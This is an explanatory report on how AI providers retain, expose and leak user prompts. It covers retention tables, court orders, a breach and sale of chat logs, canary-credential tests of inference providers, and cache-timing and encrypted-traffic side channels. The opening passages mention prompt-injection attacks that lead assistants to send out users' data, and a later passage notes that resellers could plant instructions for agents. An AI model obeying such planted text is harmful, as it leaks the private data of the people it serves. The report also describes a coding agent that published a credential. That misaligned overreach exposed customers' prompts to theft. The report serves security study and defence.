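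Other flaws may never become public. A vendor that finds one itself can fix it quietly, as OpenAI and Anthropic might have done with the problems they said they had already identified. Google treats some kinds of data theft through Antigravity as known issues and pays no reward for reporting them, which gives researchers less reason to look. Public reports also arrive late. Check Point described the DNS channel publicly 38 days after the fix, and news of the Lockdown Mode bypass appeared 48 days after OpenAI closed it. The delay protects users while a vendor works on a fix, but it keeps the public record out of date.

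The accounts of these product flaws include no named person whose data a criminal stole, which could mean that such thefts are still rare. Google suggests that attackers had little incentive because the attacks seemed difficult and hijacked AI systems often did not carry out harmful actions reliably. It expects this to change as agents become more capable and attackers automate their work. The web surveys are also consistent with few criminals having tried, at least with crude methods on public pages.

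But the lack of known victims is weaker evidence than it appears, because victims would not notice many of these thefts. The assistant gives a normal answer, and the bank reference is still in the mailbox. If a fraudster uses it months later, the person has no particular reason to suspect a web page their assistant once summarised. Vendors rarely publish how many attempted attacks they detect, so outsiders can't tell whether vendors detect very few or don't count them.

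Who could detect the theft depends on the channel used. With EchoLeak, the employee's own browser requested the image, so the employer might have had a record of the request. With ShadowLeak, the request came from OpenAI's servers. In the attack through the package store, both the theft and the delivery took place inside OpenAI's systems, and only OpenAI could check whether anyone besides the researchers had used the attack. Divya and TechRadar report that OpenAI shut the store down, but neither mentions a search for earlier misuse.

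## What AI services keep: policies, court orders and exposed records

A vendor needs records of its systems' activity to find out whether anyone exploited a flaw before it was fixed. Those records can also contain users' private data, such as a bank reference that an assistant looked up once and never needed again. AI companies publish how long they intend to keep this data, but court orders, leaked documents and badly secured storage have shown that the published periods don't fully determine how long it is kept or who can see it.

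### Why companies store prompts

A chatbot has to keep conversations for users to return to them. Vendors also store prompts to detect abuse, because some attacks become visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the model's safeguards. A system that checks each request and then discards it could miss the pattern.

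Google keeps chats for 72 hours even for users who have turned off activity saving, partly so that the data is available if a system fails. The law also requires providers to store some data. They must report apparent child sexual abuse material, keep financial records and comply with valid subpoenas.

The objection to keeping records is that someone could subpoena, sell or steal them. Each risk has since become a real dispute or incident, although in the theft case nobody has shown that any records were taken.

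### Published periods

The retention periods in the table come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and developer documentation, Google's privacy notice, and three Anthropic pages: *How long do you store my data?* for personal accounts, *How long do you store my organization’s data?* for businesses, and *Covered Models* for Anthropic's most capable models. An API is the interface developers use to send requests to a model from their own software.

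| Service | Data | How long the company keeps it | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal | Saved chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | November 2026 |
| ChatGPT, personal | Temporary chats | Up to 30 days | November 2026 |
| Claude, personal | Saved chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | July 2026 |
| Claude, personal | Chats the user allows for training | Up to 5 years, de-identified | July 2026 |
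| Claude, personal and business | Chats flagged as breaking the rules | Up to 2 years, and up to 7 years for the safety scores | July 2026 |
| Claude, personal and business | Feedback and related data | 5 years | July 2026 |
| Gemini, personal | Saved chats | 18 months, unless the user picks another period | August 2026 |
| Gemini, personal | Temporary chats, or all chats with "Keep Activity" off | 72 hours | August 2026 |
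| Gemini, personal | Chats that people have reviewed, including feedback | Up to 3 years | August 2026 |
| OpenAI API | Abuse-monitoring logs | Up to 30 days | November 2026 |
| Anthropic API | Prompts and outputs | Up to 30 days | June 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5 and later, business | Prompts and outputs | At least 30 days by default | November 2026 |

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, set no fixed retention periods in its February 2025 privacy policy. The company said it kept personal data for as long as needed, stored the data on servers in China, and could use it to train and improve its technology.

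### Exceptions for personal accounts

Suppose the person in the running example types the bank reference into a chat and deletes the chat the same day. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the text should be gone within 30 days. But if Anthropic's automated safety system flagged the chat, even by mistake, the company may keep it for two years. If a Google reviewer had already read the chat, deleting it would not remove the reviewed copy, which Google may keep for up to three years without a link to the account.

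OpenAI's 30-day deletion period has two exceptions, neither with a fixed time limit. OpenAI may keep a chat for security or legal reasons, and its *Europe privacy policy* adds that it may retain content or accounts banned for breaking its rules. It also doesn't delete chats that it has already de-identified and separated from the user's account, which it may do when the user allows training. OpenAI promises not to re-identify these chats unless the law requires it.

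The companies also differ on training. OpenAI may train on personal chats unless the user opts out, while Anthropic does so if the user allows it. Google's "Keep Activity" setting controls whether the company trains on chats, but not whether it anonymises them to improve its services. All three exclude some kind of temporary or incognito chat from training, although OpenAI states that its exclusion lasts only while the chat remains temporary, and saving the chat makes it an ordinary one.

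When a user opts out of training, Anthropic stops using their old and new chats for future training, but the data stays in training runs already in progress and in finished models. Removing it from a finished model's weights would require the unlearning methods that experiments have found unreliable.

Deleting a conversation can also leave copies elsewhere in the product. ChatGPT keeps files saved to its Library until the user deletes them there. It keeps files added to a custom GPT or a project until someone deletes the file or the GPT or project that holds it. It also stores long-term memory notes separately from conversations. A temporary chat doesn't create or update these notes, but a personalised temporary chat can read them, so it may still bring the bank reference back into the context window.

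### What browsing agents store

An agent that operates a browser can record much more than the user types. OpenAI's earlier agent viewed web pages by taking screenshots of its browser window. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* states that these stayed in the conversation history until the user deleted the chat, and that OpenAI then removed them within 90 days, compared with 30 days for ordinary chats. A screenshot of a mailbox could therefore preserve the bank's message even if the user's task concerned a different email.

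Authorised staff and outside service providers could view those screenshots to investigate abuse, give support, handle legal matters or, unless the user had opted out, improve the model. The agent took no screenshots while the user controlled the browser, which protected typed passwords but not whatever was on the screen once the agent resumed.

OpenAI has retired that agent and now offers a browser that runs on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* states that passwords entered through a secure form are not visible to the model and that ChatGPT doesn't store them. But the browser stays signed in to websites until each session expires or the user clears it, so if someone signs in to a bank for one task, later tasks can use that session. The help page gives no separate retention period for web pages and refers users to their general data settings.

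Another retired product, the Atlas browser, had its own store of memories, and the data it collected can remain after the product is gone. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement*, deleting ChatGPT conversations doesn't delete Atlas memories or cookies, and users shouldn't assume that uninstalling the browser does either. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* also describes a setting that controlled whether the company could train on the content a person browsed.

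Google's notice lists the data its assistant collects, including screen captures and other page content from a remote browser, cookies that contain login information, and the steps the model takes while working on a task. Deleting Gemini activity doesn't delete data that other Google services saved while working with Gemini.

### What a ZDR contract covers

Business terms are stricter about training. OpenAI has not trained on API data since March 2023 unless the customer opts in, and Anthropic states that it has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission. Both still keep API prompts for up to 30 days by default, so customers face the ordinary risk of storage even when their data isn't used for training.

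ZDR is meant to remove that risk, but OpenAI must approve customers before they can use it. Anthropic reviews requests one organisation at a time, so a company with several organisations on its platform could have ZDR for one and ordinary retention for another.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) calls ZDR "a clear promise", but the company's developer documentation shows that its scope depends on which features a customer uses. With ZDR on, OpenAI leaves customer content out of its abuse-monitoring logs, and the main features for generating text don't save their responses. Several other features may still store data:

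- Conversations, uploaded files and searchable document collections can remain until someone deletes them.
- An encrypted prompt cache can last up to 24 hours.
- Audio responses can remain for an hour.
- Images and files that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material go to manual review.

A company with ZDR might build an assistant for its staff. If the assistant sends the bank's message as text in an ordinary request, OpenAI should keep nothing beyond the cache, but if it uploads the message as a file, the file may stay on OpenAI's servers indefinitely. The contract is the same in both cases, and employees can't tell which method the developer chose.

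OpenAI also offers Modified Abuse Monitoring, which keeps content out of the abuse logs but lets features store data as usual. If a supplier says only that its prompts "aren't logged", it could have either arrangement.

OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention (ZDR) for particular models and customers after written notice. In one version of this withdrawal, it keeps the content encrypted and bars human review unless the law requires it. In the other, which it reserves for investigating or preventing severe risks, staff may read content that its classifiers have flagged.

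Customers can check the zero data retention (ZDR) setting in their account menu, but they can't inspect the provider's servers to confirm that it is followed. Outside tests have found cases in which providers apparently did not honour ZDR.

### Anthropic's thirty-day rule

The conflict between monitoring and privacy became a commercial dispute in 2026. On June 9, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 and required 30 days of data retention for both, even for customers who had zero data retention with older models. It argued that the new models' capabilities made misuse much more dangerous, and that detecting serious misuse required comparing activity across sessions and accounts.

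By default, no Anthropic employee could read a retained conversation. A small group of approved reviewers could do so through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and a log they couldn't alter recorded each access.

Many customers still objected. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models, and that Microsoft restricted their internal use. The objection was partly practical. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a company that lets another firm hold its data may have to notify all its customers and change its contracts.

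In August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for misuse across related requests without showing their content to OpenAI staff. OpenAI learns only the type of activity and its severity. Early in September, Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and offered eligible customers temporary zero data retention until it was ready. As of November, the default for Fable 5 and its successors was still to retain data for at least 30 days.

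Both systems can keep the monitored data in cloud storage that the customer controls. This helps a bank that already protects such data and doesn't want a second company to hold it. But the text no longer disappears after the request. OpenAI requires customers who combine zero data retention (ZDR) with the new system to set up their own storage, so although the provider keeps nothing, a customer that previously kept no copy now has to keep one. A court could order that customer to hand it over, or an intruder could steal it.

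Willing recommends that buyers ask separately about prompts, responses, logs, metadata and safety signals, and ask where the data is and who holds the encryption keys. This is sensible because a provider could truthfully promise to discard every prompt but still record which employee's request triggered a warning, and for what type of activity.

### The people who read ChatGPT conversations

Internal documents obtained by the news site 404 Media describe another use of stored chats. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real users' prompts, sometimes including whole conversations. The contractors summarise what the user seems to want, then rate and criticise several possible responses. Their work is meant to make ChatGPT more helpful and less likely to flatter its users. It is separate from OpenAI's safety reviews of people who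 seem to be planning to hurt others.

The contractors didn't see usernames, but some prompts came with a summary of the user's memories, which could include where in the world the person lived and what they had used ChatGPT for. Some users had asked ChatGPT to keep the conversation to itself, so they evidently didn't expect anyone to read it.

OpenAI told 404 Media that it runs conversations through a version of its Privacy Filter, a model that detects and removes personal information, before contractors see them. It acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. In its description of the filter, OpenAI warns that it can miss uncommon identifiers, a category that would include bank references. Contractors were instructed to escalate tasks that contained personal information, but they could do so only after reading it.

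This is stronger evidence than most leaks because Cox saw the instructions and real prompts, and OpenAI confirmed the main point. Anthropic also confirmed to 404 Media that it uses human review to improve its models, though Cox's account describes OpenAI's process.

OpenAI's privacy policy discloses that it may train on users' content and share personal data with vendors. Few people would infer from this that a contractor might read one of their conversations alongside a summary of their life. Google more plainly warns Gemini users not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see.

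### The order to preserve ChatGPT conversations

In May 2025, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. *The New York Times* was suing OpenAI over the use of its articles, and the newspaper and other plaintiffs wanted the output kept as possible evidence.

OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) states that the court order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, as well as API customers without zero data retention (ZDR). OpenAI had to keep chats even after users deleted them. It appealed the order and moved the data to a separate system that only a small legal and security team could access.

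ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu and API customers using zero data retention (ZDR) were exempt from the court order. The court had excluded Enterprise, whereas OpenAI told its ZDR customers that the order didn't affect their data "because it is not stored". A court could later have reversed Enterprise's exemption, but it couldn't have recovered prompts that OpenAI had already discarded. This is the best evidence that not storing data protects users in a way that a promise of confidentiality can't.

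OpenAI's duty to preserve new conversations ended on September 26, 2025. OpenAI kept some data from April to September 2025 because the plaintiffs still demanded it, but excluded conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. In October, OpenAI wrote that it would not hand this data to anyone "at this time". It had promised to delete the data within 30 days, but had not announced when it would stop storing it.

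In November 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang also ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations. District judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. The conversations dated from December 2022 to November 2024, before the preservation order, so OpenAI had already kept them under its ordinary practices when that order took effect.

OpenAI removed identifying details before sharing the sample, and the plaintiffs' lawyers had to keep it confidential, so the risk to any one person was probably small. But the case shows that a user's chats can become evidence in a dispute that has nothing to do with them. It also shows that the exception for legal obligations, which appears in nearly every retention policy, can override the stated retention period.

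### An open storage bucket and a bankruptcy sale

A company can also expose stored data by accident. In October 2026, the security news site Cybernews reported that 302.ai, a router that gives customers access to models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, had left a cloud storage area open to the public. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026) summarises the researchers' findings.

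The storage held 17.6 million files. Images, video and audio made up almost all of the 22.7 terabytes, but more than 144,000 files were chat logs with users' prompts, the models' responses and the time of each exchange. Some logs contained dates of birth, contact details and home addresses. More than 26,000 compressed archives held conversation summaries and attached files.

The researchers found no evidence that criminals had accessed the data, but they may not have been able to see who else had visited. The data went offline after the researchers contacted 302.ai.

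The router received the prompts before the model's provider did and kept its own copies. No flaw at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google caused the exposure, and a ZDR contract with any of them would not have prevented it. Some of the people affected may never have heard of 302.ai, because companies had built services on it. One set of logs came from a sex doll manufacturer's customer-support chatbot, whose users would have thought they were writing to the manufacturer.

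A failing company can also sell its stored conversations. Under OpenAI's privacy policy, personal data may go to a successor in a bankruptcy or reorganisation "along with other assets". Character.AI, whose users talk to artificial companions, announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. The attorneys general of 42 states objected to a sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026).

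The company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), reports that a buyer won the platform in early December with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. User data is to move with the service, except for accounts and data belonging to people under 18. If the court approves the sale, adult users' conversations will go to an owner they didn't choose. People often tell a companion chatbot things they would not put in an email, so a change of owner may matter more to them than a change in the retention period.

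### Storage limits and erasure under EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a company keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as its purpose requires, with some allowance for archives, research and statistics. The regulation doesn't set a number of days, so a company that keeps flagged chats for two years must be able to justify that period. Willing reports that 30-day retention conflicted with the GDPR for some of Anthropic's customers, but the regulation doesn't forbid 30-day retention in itself. What a business may do depends on its purpose, its legal grounds and its contract with the provider.

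People can ask a company to erase their data, for instance when the company no longer needs the data, when they withdraw the consent it relied on, or when it has processed the data unlawfully. The company must respond within a month, but can take two more months for complex requests. A provider that handles data for a business customer must delete or return the data when the service ends if the customer asks, unless the law requires the provider to keep it.

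A company's legal basis for using data affects what users can demand. Google relies on its "legitimate interests" when it uses Gemini data to develop machine-learning technology, and people in the EU can object to processing that relies on this basis. If Google has no overriding reason to continue, they can request erasure. The GDPR doesn't apply to truly anonymous data, but removing a name is not enough if someone could still identify the person from the rest of the text. It is therefore hard to judge whether "de-identified" chats are exempt without seeing them.

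The right to erasure has an exception for legal duties under EU or member state law, so an American preservation order doesn't automatically qualify. A separate exception for legal claims might apply. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was complying with the order because it had to follow the law, but argued that the demand didn't meet OpenAI's privacy standards.

The GDPR also requires companies to be able to show that they comply, and regulators can investigate them. OpenAI keeps a record of each erasure request so that it can verify its own compliance, but the person who made the request receives only the company's answer.

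## Outside tests of how providers handle prompts

Outsiders can't search a provider's servers to check its claims about stored data, but they can send it a secret that triggers an alert if anyone uses it. Researchers at the security company Dragos did this about two million times in 2026. Outsiders can also record what chat websites send to trackers, time providers' responses, and measure how much an eavesdropper can learn from encrypted traffic.

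### Two million prompts with traps

HD Moore published the Dragos results on November 19 in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026). Between July and November, his team had sent widely used AI services prompts that each contained unique secrets. The secrets included web addresses, domain names, passwords and keys for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026), the AWS keys were real but opened empty accounts that logged every use.

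Each secret appeared in only one prompt, so when somebody used a secret, Dragos could tell which prompt it came from and which model, router and privacy setting that prompt had used. A false alarm is unlikely because nobody could have found the secret anywhere else.

An alarm doesn't always show which company leaked the secret, since a prompt may pass through several on its way to a model, so Dragos also traced the routes. Each request contained the address of an image on a Dragos server, and any system that fetched the image revealed its own internet address and the time of the fetch. The researchers also sent slightly malformed requests to trigger errors. Each router wraps the error message from the next system in its own, so the final message shows the chain. They traced about 2,000 routes, and several hundred included a system they could not identify.

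### Theft from three providers

Dragos found that attackers had stolen prompts from at least three inference providers. The earliest breach dated from mid-July, and none of the providers knew until Dragos told them. The attackers took prompts planted as bait, but the providers had processed these alongside real customers' requests. The attackers almost certainly copied the customers' requests too, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026).

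The largest breach involved about 200 AWS keys, which Dragos had sent to one provider during a few short windows in late October. The attacker stole every request sent in those windows, including some that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers that the attacker copied requests as they entered the provider's systems. KBY Technologies notes that this explanation is unconfirmed. If it is right, the copying happened before any retention setting could take effect.

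In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests were marked ZDR. The providers may still have kept their promise, because an intruder who reads requests as they arrive gets them even if the provider later discards them. "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside," Moore wrote. ZDR still reduces what an intruder can take, since someone who breaks in today can't steal last month's prompts if the provider has deleted them.

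The thieves tested some keys within hours. They listed stored files, searched for more passwords, and tried to create new users to keep their access if the owner cancelled the key. They also tried to enable models in Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, which would have let them use the models at the victim's expense. In total, they made tens of thousands of requests to AWS.

One attacker appears to have broken into two of the providers. Secrets sent to both turned up together on one rented server almost immediately. On November 1 the same attacker began using ARTEX, an AI-driven tool that tests computer systems for weaknesses, but only to confirm that keys the attacker already had still worked.

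### Resellers who read the prompts they relay

Other prompts leaked without a break-in. On an open inference marketplace, anyone can offer to run a model, and the cheapest seller gets the request. Dragos found sellers who offered the lowest prices, turned on request logging and collected whatever customers sent.

Some of the sellers seemed to be individuals on home internet connections. One person in France, using a Mac, took passwords from two prompts and typed login attempts by hand. The same computer was later used to test several of the planted AWS keys. The marketplace had given these sellers the prompts to answer, and their misconduct was reading the prompts and trying the passwords.

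A customer could reach such a seller without choosing to. One of the keys tested from France had travelled through a different router, which was forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace without telling customers. The router's operator told Dragos that it had stopped doing this. Another seller added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt. A seller that can add text to prompts could plant an instruction for an agent as easily as the author of a hostile web page.

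Dragos believes that some of the cheap capacity on these marketplaces runs on stolen keys (Cornelißen, 2026), which would also link the resellers to the break-ins. A thief who finds an AWS key in one customer's prompt may therefore be able to use it to sell another customer access to a model.

McDaniel (2026) argues in *Dragos Canary Study* that a privacy flag binds only the first company that receives a prompt, and that every later one can read the prompt and the response. McDaniel works for GitGuardian, which sells software for keeping secrets out of prompts, but the argument doesn't depend on trusting GitGuardian, because a router that passes a request to an unknown seller can't guarantee what that seller will store.

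### Links that somebody opened

A visit to a planted web address is weaker evidence of wrongdoing than the use of a planted key. Software opens links for innocent reasons, such as checking for malware, showing a preview, or answering a question about the page. There is almost no innocent reason to use a key to log in to a stranger's cloud account and list the files.

Dragos found that from July to October, an unnamed Chinese AI lab's systems visited the planted addresses in over half of the prompts that its models received. They also visited the addresses in about two-thirds of the prompts marked ZDR or "no data collection", so the markings evidently did not prevent it. The same program fetched links from prompts sent to American hosting companies that resell the lab's models, so those prompts, or at least the links in them, must have reached the lab.

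MiniMax, a Chinese developer, said that its security monitoring had opened web addresses found in prompts. Such monitoring could produce many of the visits that Dragos recorded, and a provider could check a link while answering a request without storing anything. The check can still leak data, because many services protect a private document only with an address that is hard to guess, and a scanner that opens the address receives the document. If the bank's message in the running example contained such a link to a statement, the monitoring system would have fetched the statement.

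The timing of a visit helps show whether a link was only checked or also stored. McDaniel reports that some fetching programs came back on a schedule, two or three days after a request, whichever router had carried it. A visit days later means that somebody had kept the address. One large American provider was still visiting a secret link more than two months after Dragos sent a single request to its search service. The provider had kept that part of the prompt, but not necessarily the rest, since a search company may add any address it sees to its list of pages to revisit.

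The best evidence of storage comes from a workplace chat. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one prompt, somebody posted the secret link it contained on Feishu, a Chinese messaging service for companies. Within two minutes, three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so the person who posted it must have found the rest in a stored copy. The people who opened it may have been investigating Dragos's complaint, but that doesn't change the evidence of retention. The episode proves only that the link was kept, and Dragos inferred from this that the whole prompt was too.

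A program on a different company's cloud tried to copy private code repositories mentioned in the prompts, but only when the prompts were sent to the Chinese lab's models. Security monitoring is a less natural explanation for this behavior. A security scanner might copy code to check it for malware, but someone collecting code would also try to copy it.

### How the companies responded

OpenRouter, a large router whose routes Dragos had tested, responded on November 22. According to OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), the company removed three providers from its platform, withdrew ZDR status from 125 endpoints (each being one provider's offer of one model) and notified all customers who might have been affected. It withdrew the status from some endpoints only as a precaution, so the 125 may include endpoints that had complied with ZDR. The company also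 said that the tests had shown no breach of its own systems.

OpenRouter is adapting Dragos's method to keep testing providers, and is checking whether they forward requests to others. Its ZDR label previously depended on data policies that some providers evidently did not follow. OpenRouter will now require "appropriate assurances and validation" before it restores ZDR status to an endpoint.

Neither Dragos nor OpenRouter has named the three providers on its list or said whether the two lists match. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, writes that OpenRouter "apparently" removed AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala, but the source is a post on the social network X.

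Three providers have published notices about incidents, which Cornelißen summarises:

| Provider | What happened, according to the provider | Requests affected | Kind of leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together AI | Somebody used an exposed credential to download stored samples of prompts | Requests to three models, mainly on June 24 and July 4, 8 and 14 | Theft of stored data |
| Phala | An attacker took over a server and could read requests during processing | Requests to one DeepSeek model through OpenRouter, October 21 to November 8 | Theft of data in use |
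| Novita | A routing fault sent some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax's own service | No dates given | Unintended forwarding |

Together AI's *Security event* (2026) confirms that the incident affected a subset of the prompts sent to its shared inference service in June and July. Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, explains that Together had collected these prompts for software testing and kept them in a private store on Hugging Face. An AI coding agent working on one of the company's public projects published a credential that gave access to the store. An intruder downloaded the prompts and searched them for real credentials. The prompts also included five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted.

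Together has since made zero data retention the default for new accounts and tightened its rules for coding agents. Not storing prompts is a sensible defense against this kind of theft, because the intruder took copies that the company no longer needed to answer requests.

ZDR would not have helped at Phala, because the attacker read requests while the server was handling them. Phala sells inference inside trusted execution environments, which are meant to prevent this. But according to Miller, the server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. The attack also relied on a breach of Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the protected hardware. Remote attestation is supposed to let customers detect such a gap. Phala had received 40 to 75 billion tokens a day through OpenRouter in the month up to November 11, and has received none through it since.

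Novita's notice describes a fault, not an intruder or a dishonest reseller. A customer might choose an independent host so that the model's developer never sees the prompt, and the fault removed that protection. Novita acknowledges that third parties may have read or stored the content. Faults like this can send a hosting company's prompts to a model's developer, although nobody has publicly linked Novita's fault to the fetching that Dragos observed.

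The public list is incomplete. OpenRouter says that some affected providers have published nothing, and that it notified their users anyway. The notices rest on the providers' own investigations. A canary credential can confirm that prompts leaked, but an outsider can't use it to check the cause, the dates or the number of customers affected.

### What silence proves

Most of the publicity went to the traps that were triggered, but a customer choosing a provider has to decide how much reassurance to take from the ones that weren't.

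Let q be the share of prompts that somebody copies, and u the probability that somebody uses the key in a copied prompt. Each trap then raises an alarm with probability qu and stays silent with probability 1 − qu. If the traps are independent of one another, the probability that all n of them stay silent is

(1 − qu)ⁿ.

Suppose a thief copies one prompt in a thousand (q = 0.001) and tries one in ten of the keys found there (u = 0.1). Each trap then has a probability of qu = 0.0001 of setting off an alarm. A tester who sends 10,000 traps would get one alarm on average, but the probability of getting none is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. To have a 95% chance of at least one alarm, the tester needs about 30,000 traps.

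The result depends heavily on u, which the tester can't control. For the same thief and 10,000 traps:

| Share of copied keys that somebody uses | Chance that every trap stays silent |
|---|---|
| All | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10 | 37% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% |
| None | 100% |

The last row covers a provider that stores every prompt and never touches the keys. No number of canary credentials can expose it.

A tester can also calculate how much copying could have occurred even though no trap was triggered. With n traps, qu could be as high as about 3/n at the usual 95% confidence level, which is 0.0003 for 10,000 traps. If the thief uses one copied key in ten, q could be as high as 0.3%, and if the thief uses one in a hundred, it could be 3%. At a provider that handles a million prompts a day, 3% is 30,000 stolen prompts a day.

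Thieves looking for cloud accounts probably have a high u. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes a separate trap in which six machines stole 53 canary AWS credentials over six days and tried to use each one on Bedrock within ten seconds of stealing it. The attacker in Dragos's largest breach must also have tried nearly every key, because otherwise Dragos could not have known that every request in those windows was stolen.

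Other people who copy prompts have less reason to try an AWS key. A curious employee reading chats might ignore it, as might a company gathering training data or a spy avoiding notice. Links work better for some of them, because a person may open one without considering the risk and a program may open one automatically. A bank reference doesn't work as a trap, because its owner gets no alert when somebody reads it. The traps therefore detect the theft of cloud keys much better than the theft of the private details that most people worry about.

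The formula also assumes that copying is spread evenly over time, but thieves may work in bursts. Suppose an intruder copies every prompt on one day out of a hundred and uses one key in ten. A tester who sends all 10,000 traps on a single day picked at random has a 99% chance of missing the theft. A tester who sends 100 traps a day for 100 days will have 100 of them copied, and the chance that none of those keys is used is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000. Testing for months, as Dragos did, is therefore much more likely to detect this kind of theft than sending one large batch.

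Two million prompts spread evenly over the 2,000 routes that Dragos traced would come to only 1,000 per route. The thief in the first example would escape notice on such a route 90% of the time. Three breaches is therefore a minimum for the services tested, and the absence of alarms at a provider does not show that its customers' prompts are safe.

### Trackers on chat websites

A prompt can also leak through the web page where the user types it. Many websites include trackers, pieces of code from advertising or analytics companies that record what visitors do. On a chat website, a tracker could receive the title of a conversation or the prompt itself.

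Many chat platforms automatically title a conversation with a summary of it, so the title can reveal a good deal. A tracking company that received the title "Disputed payment at my bank" would learn what the user was worried about, but it would see a reference number only if it received the verbatim prompt in which the user had typed it.

The tracking company is usually not covered by any agreement between the platform and its inference provider. It would still have its copy of the prompts even if the provider deleted them all immediately. This kind of leakage can also affect people who never use an agent or a router. A website operator only has to install the tracker, perhaps without ever checking what it collects, for data to leak without an attacker or a technical fault.

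Evidence about trackers is easier to interpret than evidence from canaries. Trackers usually run in the visitor's browser, so a tester can record the outgoing data directly without waiting for somebody to misuse it. But a platform can also pass data to other companies from its own servers, which a recording of browser traffic would not show.

### Timing tests for shared caches

Response times can reveal that a provider has cached a prompt, even if nobody reads the stored data. A model starts its answer sooner when the opening of the prompt is already in the cache. If all of a provider's customers share one cache, one customer can send a text, time the response, and learn whether another recently sent the same opening.

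Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, used response times to test statistically whether providers cache prompts and share the caches between users. They sent a prompt to put it in the cache, sent it again, and measured how long the model took to begin its answer. They repeated this many times and compared the results with the times for new, random prompts. If the provider uses no cache, the two sets of times should differ only by chance. To test for sharing, they sent a prompt from one account and repeated it from another. They detected cache sharing between users at seven providers, including OpenAI.

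Gu and colleagues told the providers about their findings before publishing, and several made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organisations. A provider can change its caching at any time, so later customers can't assume the problem has gone for good, but anyone with two accounts can repeat the test.

An attacker would find it hard to steal the bank reference this way, because the test only confirms a guess and a random ten-digit number has ten billion possibilities. Each wrong guess may also enter the cache and confuse later measurements. The method is more useful to an attacker who already has a document and wants to know whether somebody at another company is working on it. The test can't detect ordinary logs, because a prompt stored on a disk for abuse monitoring doesn't make the next answer faster.

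### Topics inferred from encrypted traffic

Someone who can watch a user's internet connection, such as the operator of a Wi-Fi network, may learn the subject of a chatbot conversation without breaking its encryption. Aviatrix, a network-security company, describes an attack called Whisper Leak that infers topics from the sizes and timing of encrypted packets. Chatbots usually send an answer in small pieces as the model writes it. Encryption hides the words in each piece but not its approximate length, and the pattern of sizes and timing differs between topics.

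Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or introduced the attack in *Whisper Leak* (2025). They tested it on 28 models, training classifiers to distinguish questions about a sensitive topic, such as money laundering, from unrelated conversations. In a simulation with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one on the sensitive topic, the classifiers for many of the models found 5–20% of the conversations on that topic without flagging any unrelated ones.

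OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI introduced protections after the researchers reported the problem. OpenAI, for instance, adds text of random length to each piece of a streamed answer to disguise its true size. McDonald and Bar Or found that such padding, sending several tokens together, and adding decoy packets each made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it completely.

The eavesdropper learns the topic but not the words, so the bank reference stays hidden. For a journalist or a dissident, exposing the topic may be dangerous enough. The attack works even if the provider stores nothing and keeps its promises, and a canary credential wouldn't reveal it because the eavesdropper only watches.

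## Audits, certificates and attested hardware

In September 2026, Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. Outsiders had no way to check either claim. Anthropic was responding to a biologist in Copenhagen whose group's unpublished work closely resembled a finding that Anthropic credited largely to Claude.

### The Copenhagen dispute

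*Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, which Anthropic published on September 23, 2026, describes a 21-hour search of DNA data by about 950 Claude agents. The agents collected more than 200,000 enzymes of one family and wrote reports on 20 candidate systems. One candidate, from viruses that infect bacteria, had a long row of evenly spaced repeats beside the enzyme's gene. This layout resembles part of CRISPR, the gene-editing tool, but nobody yet knows what the system does.

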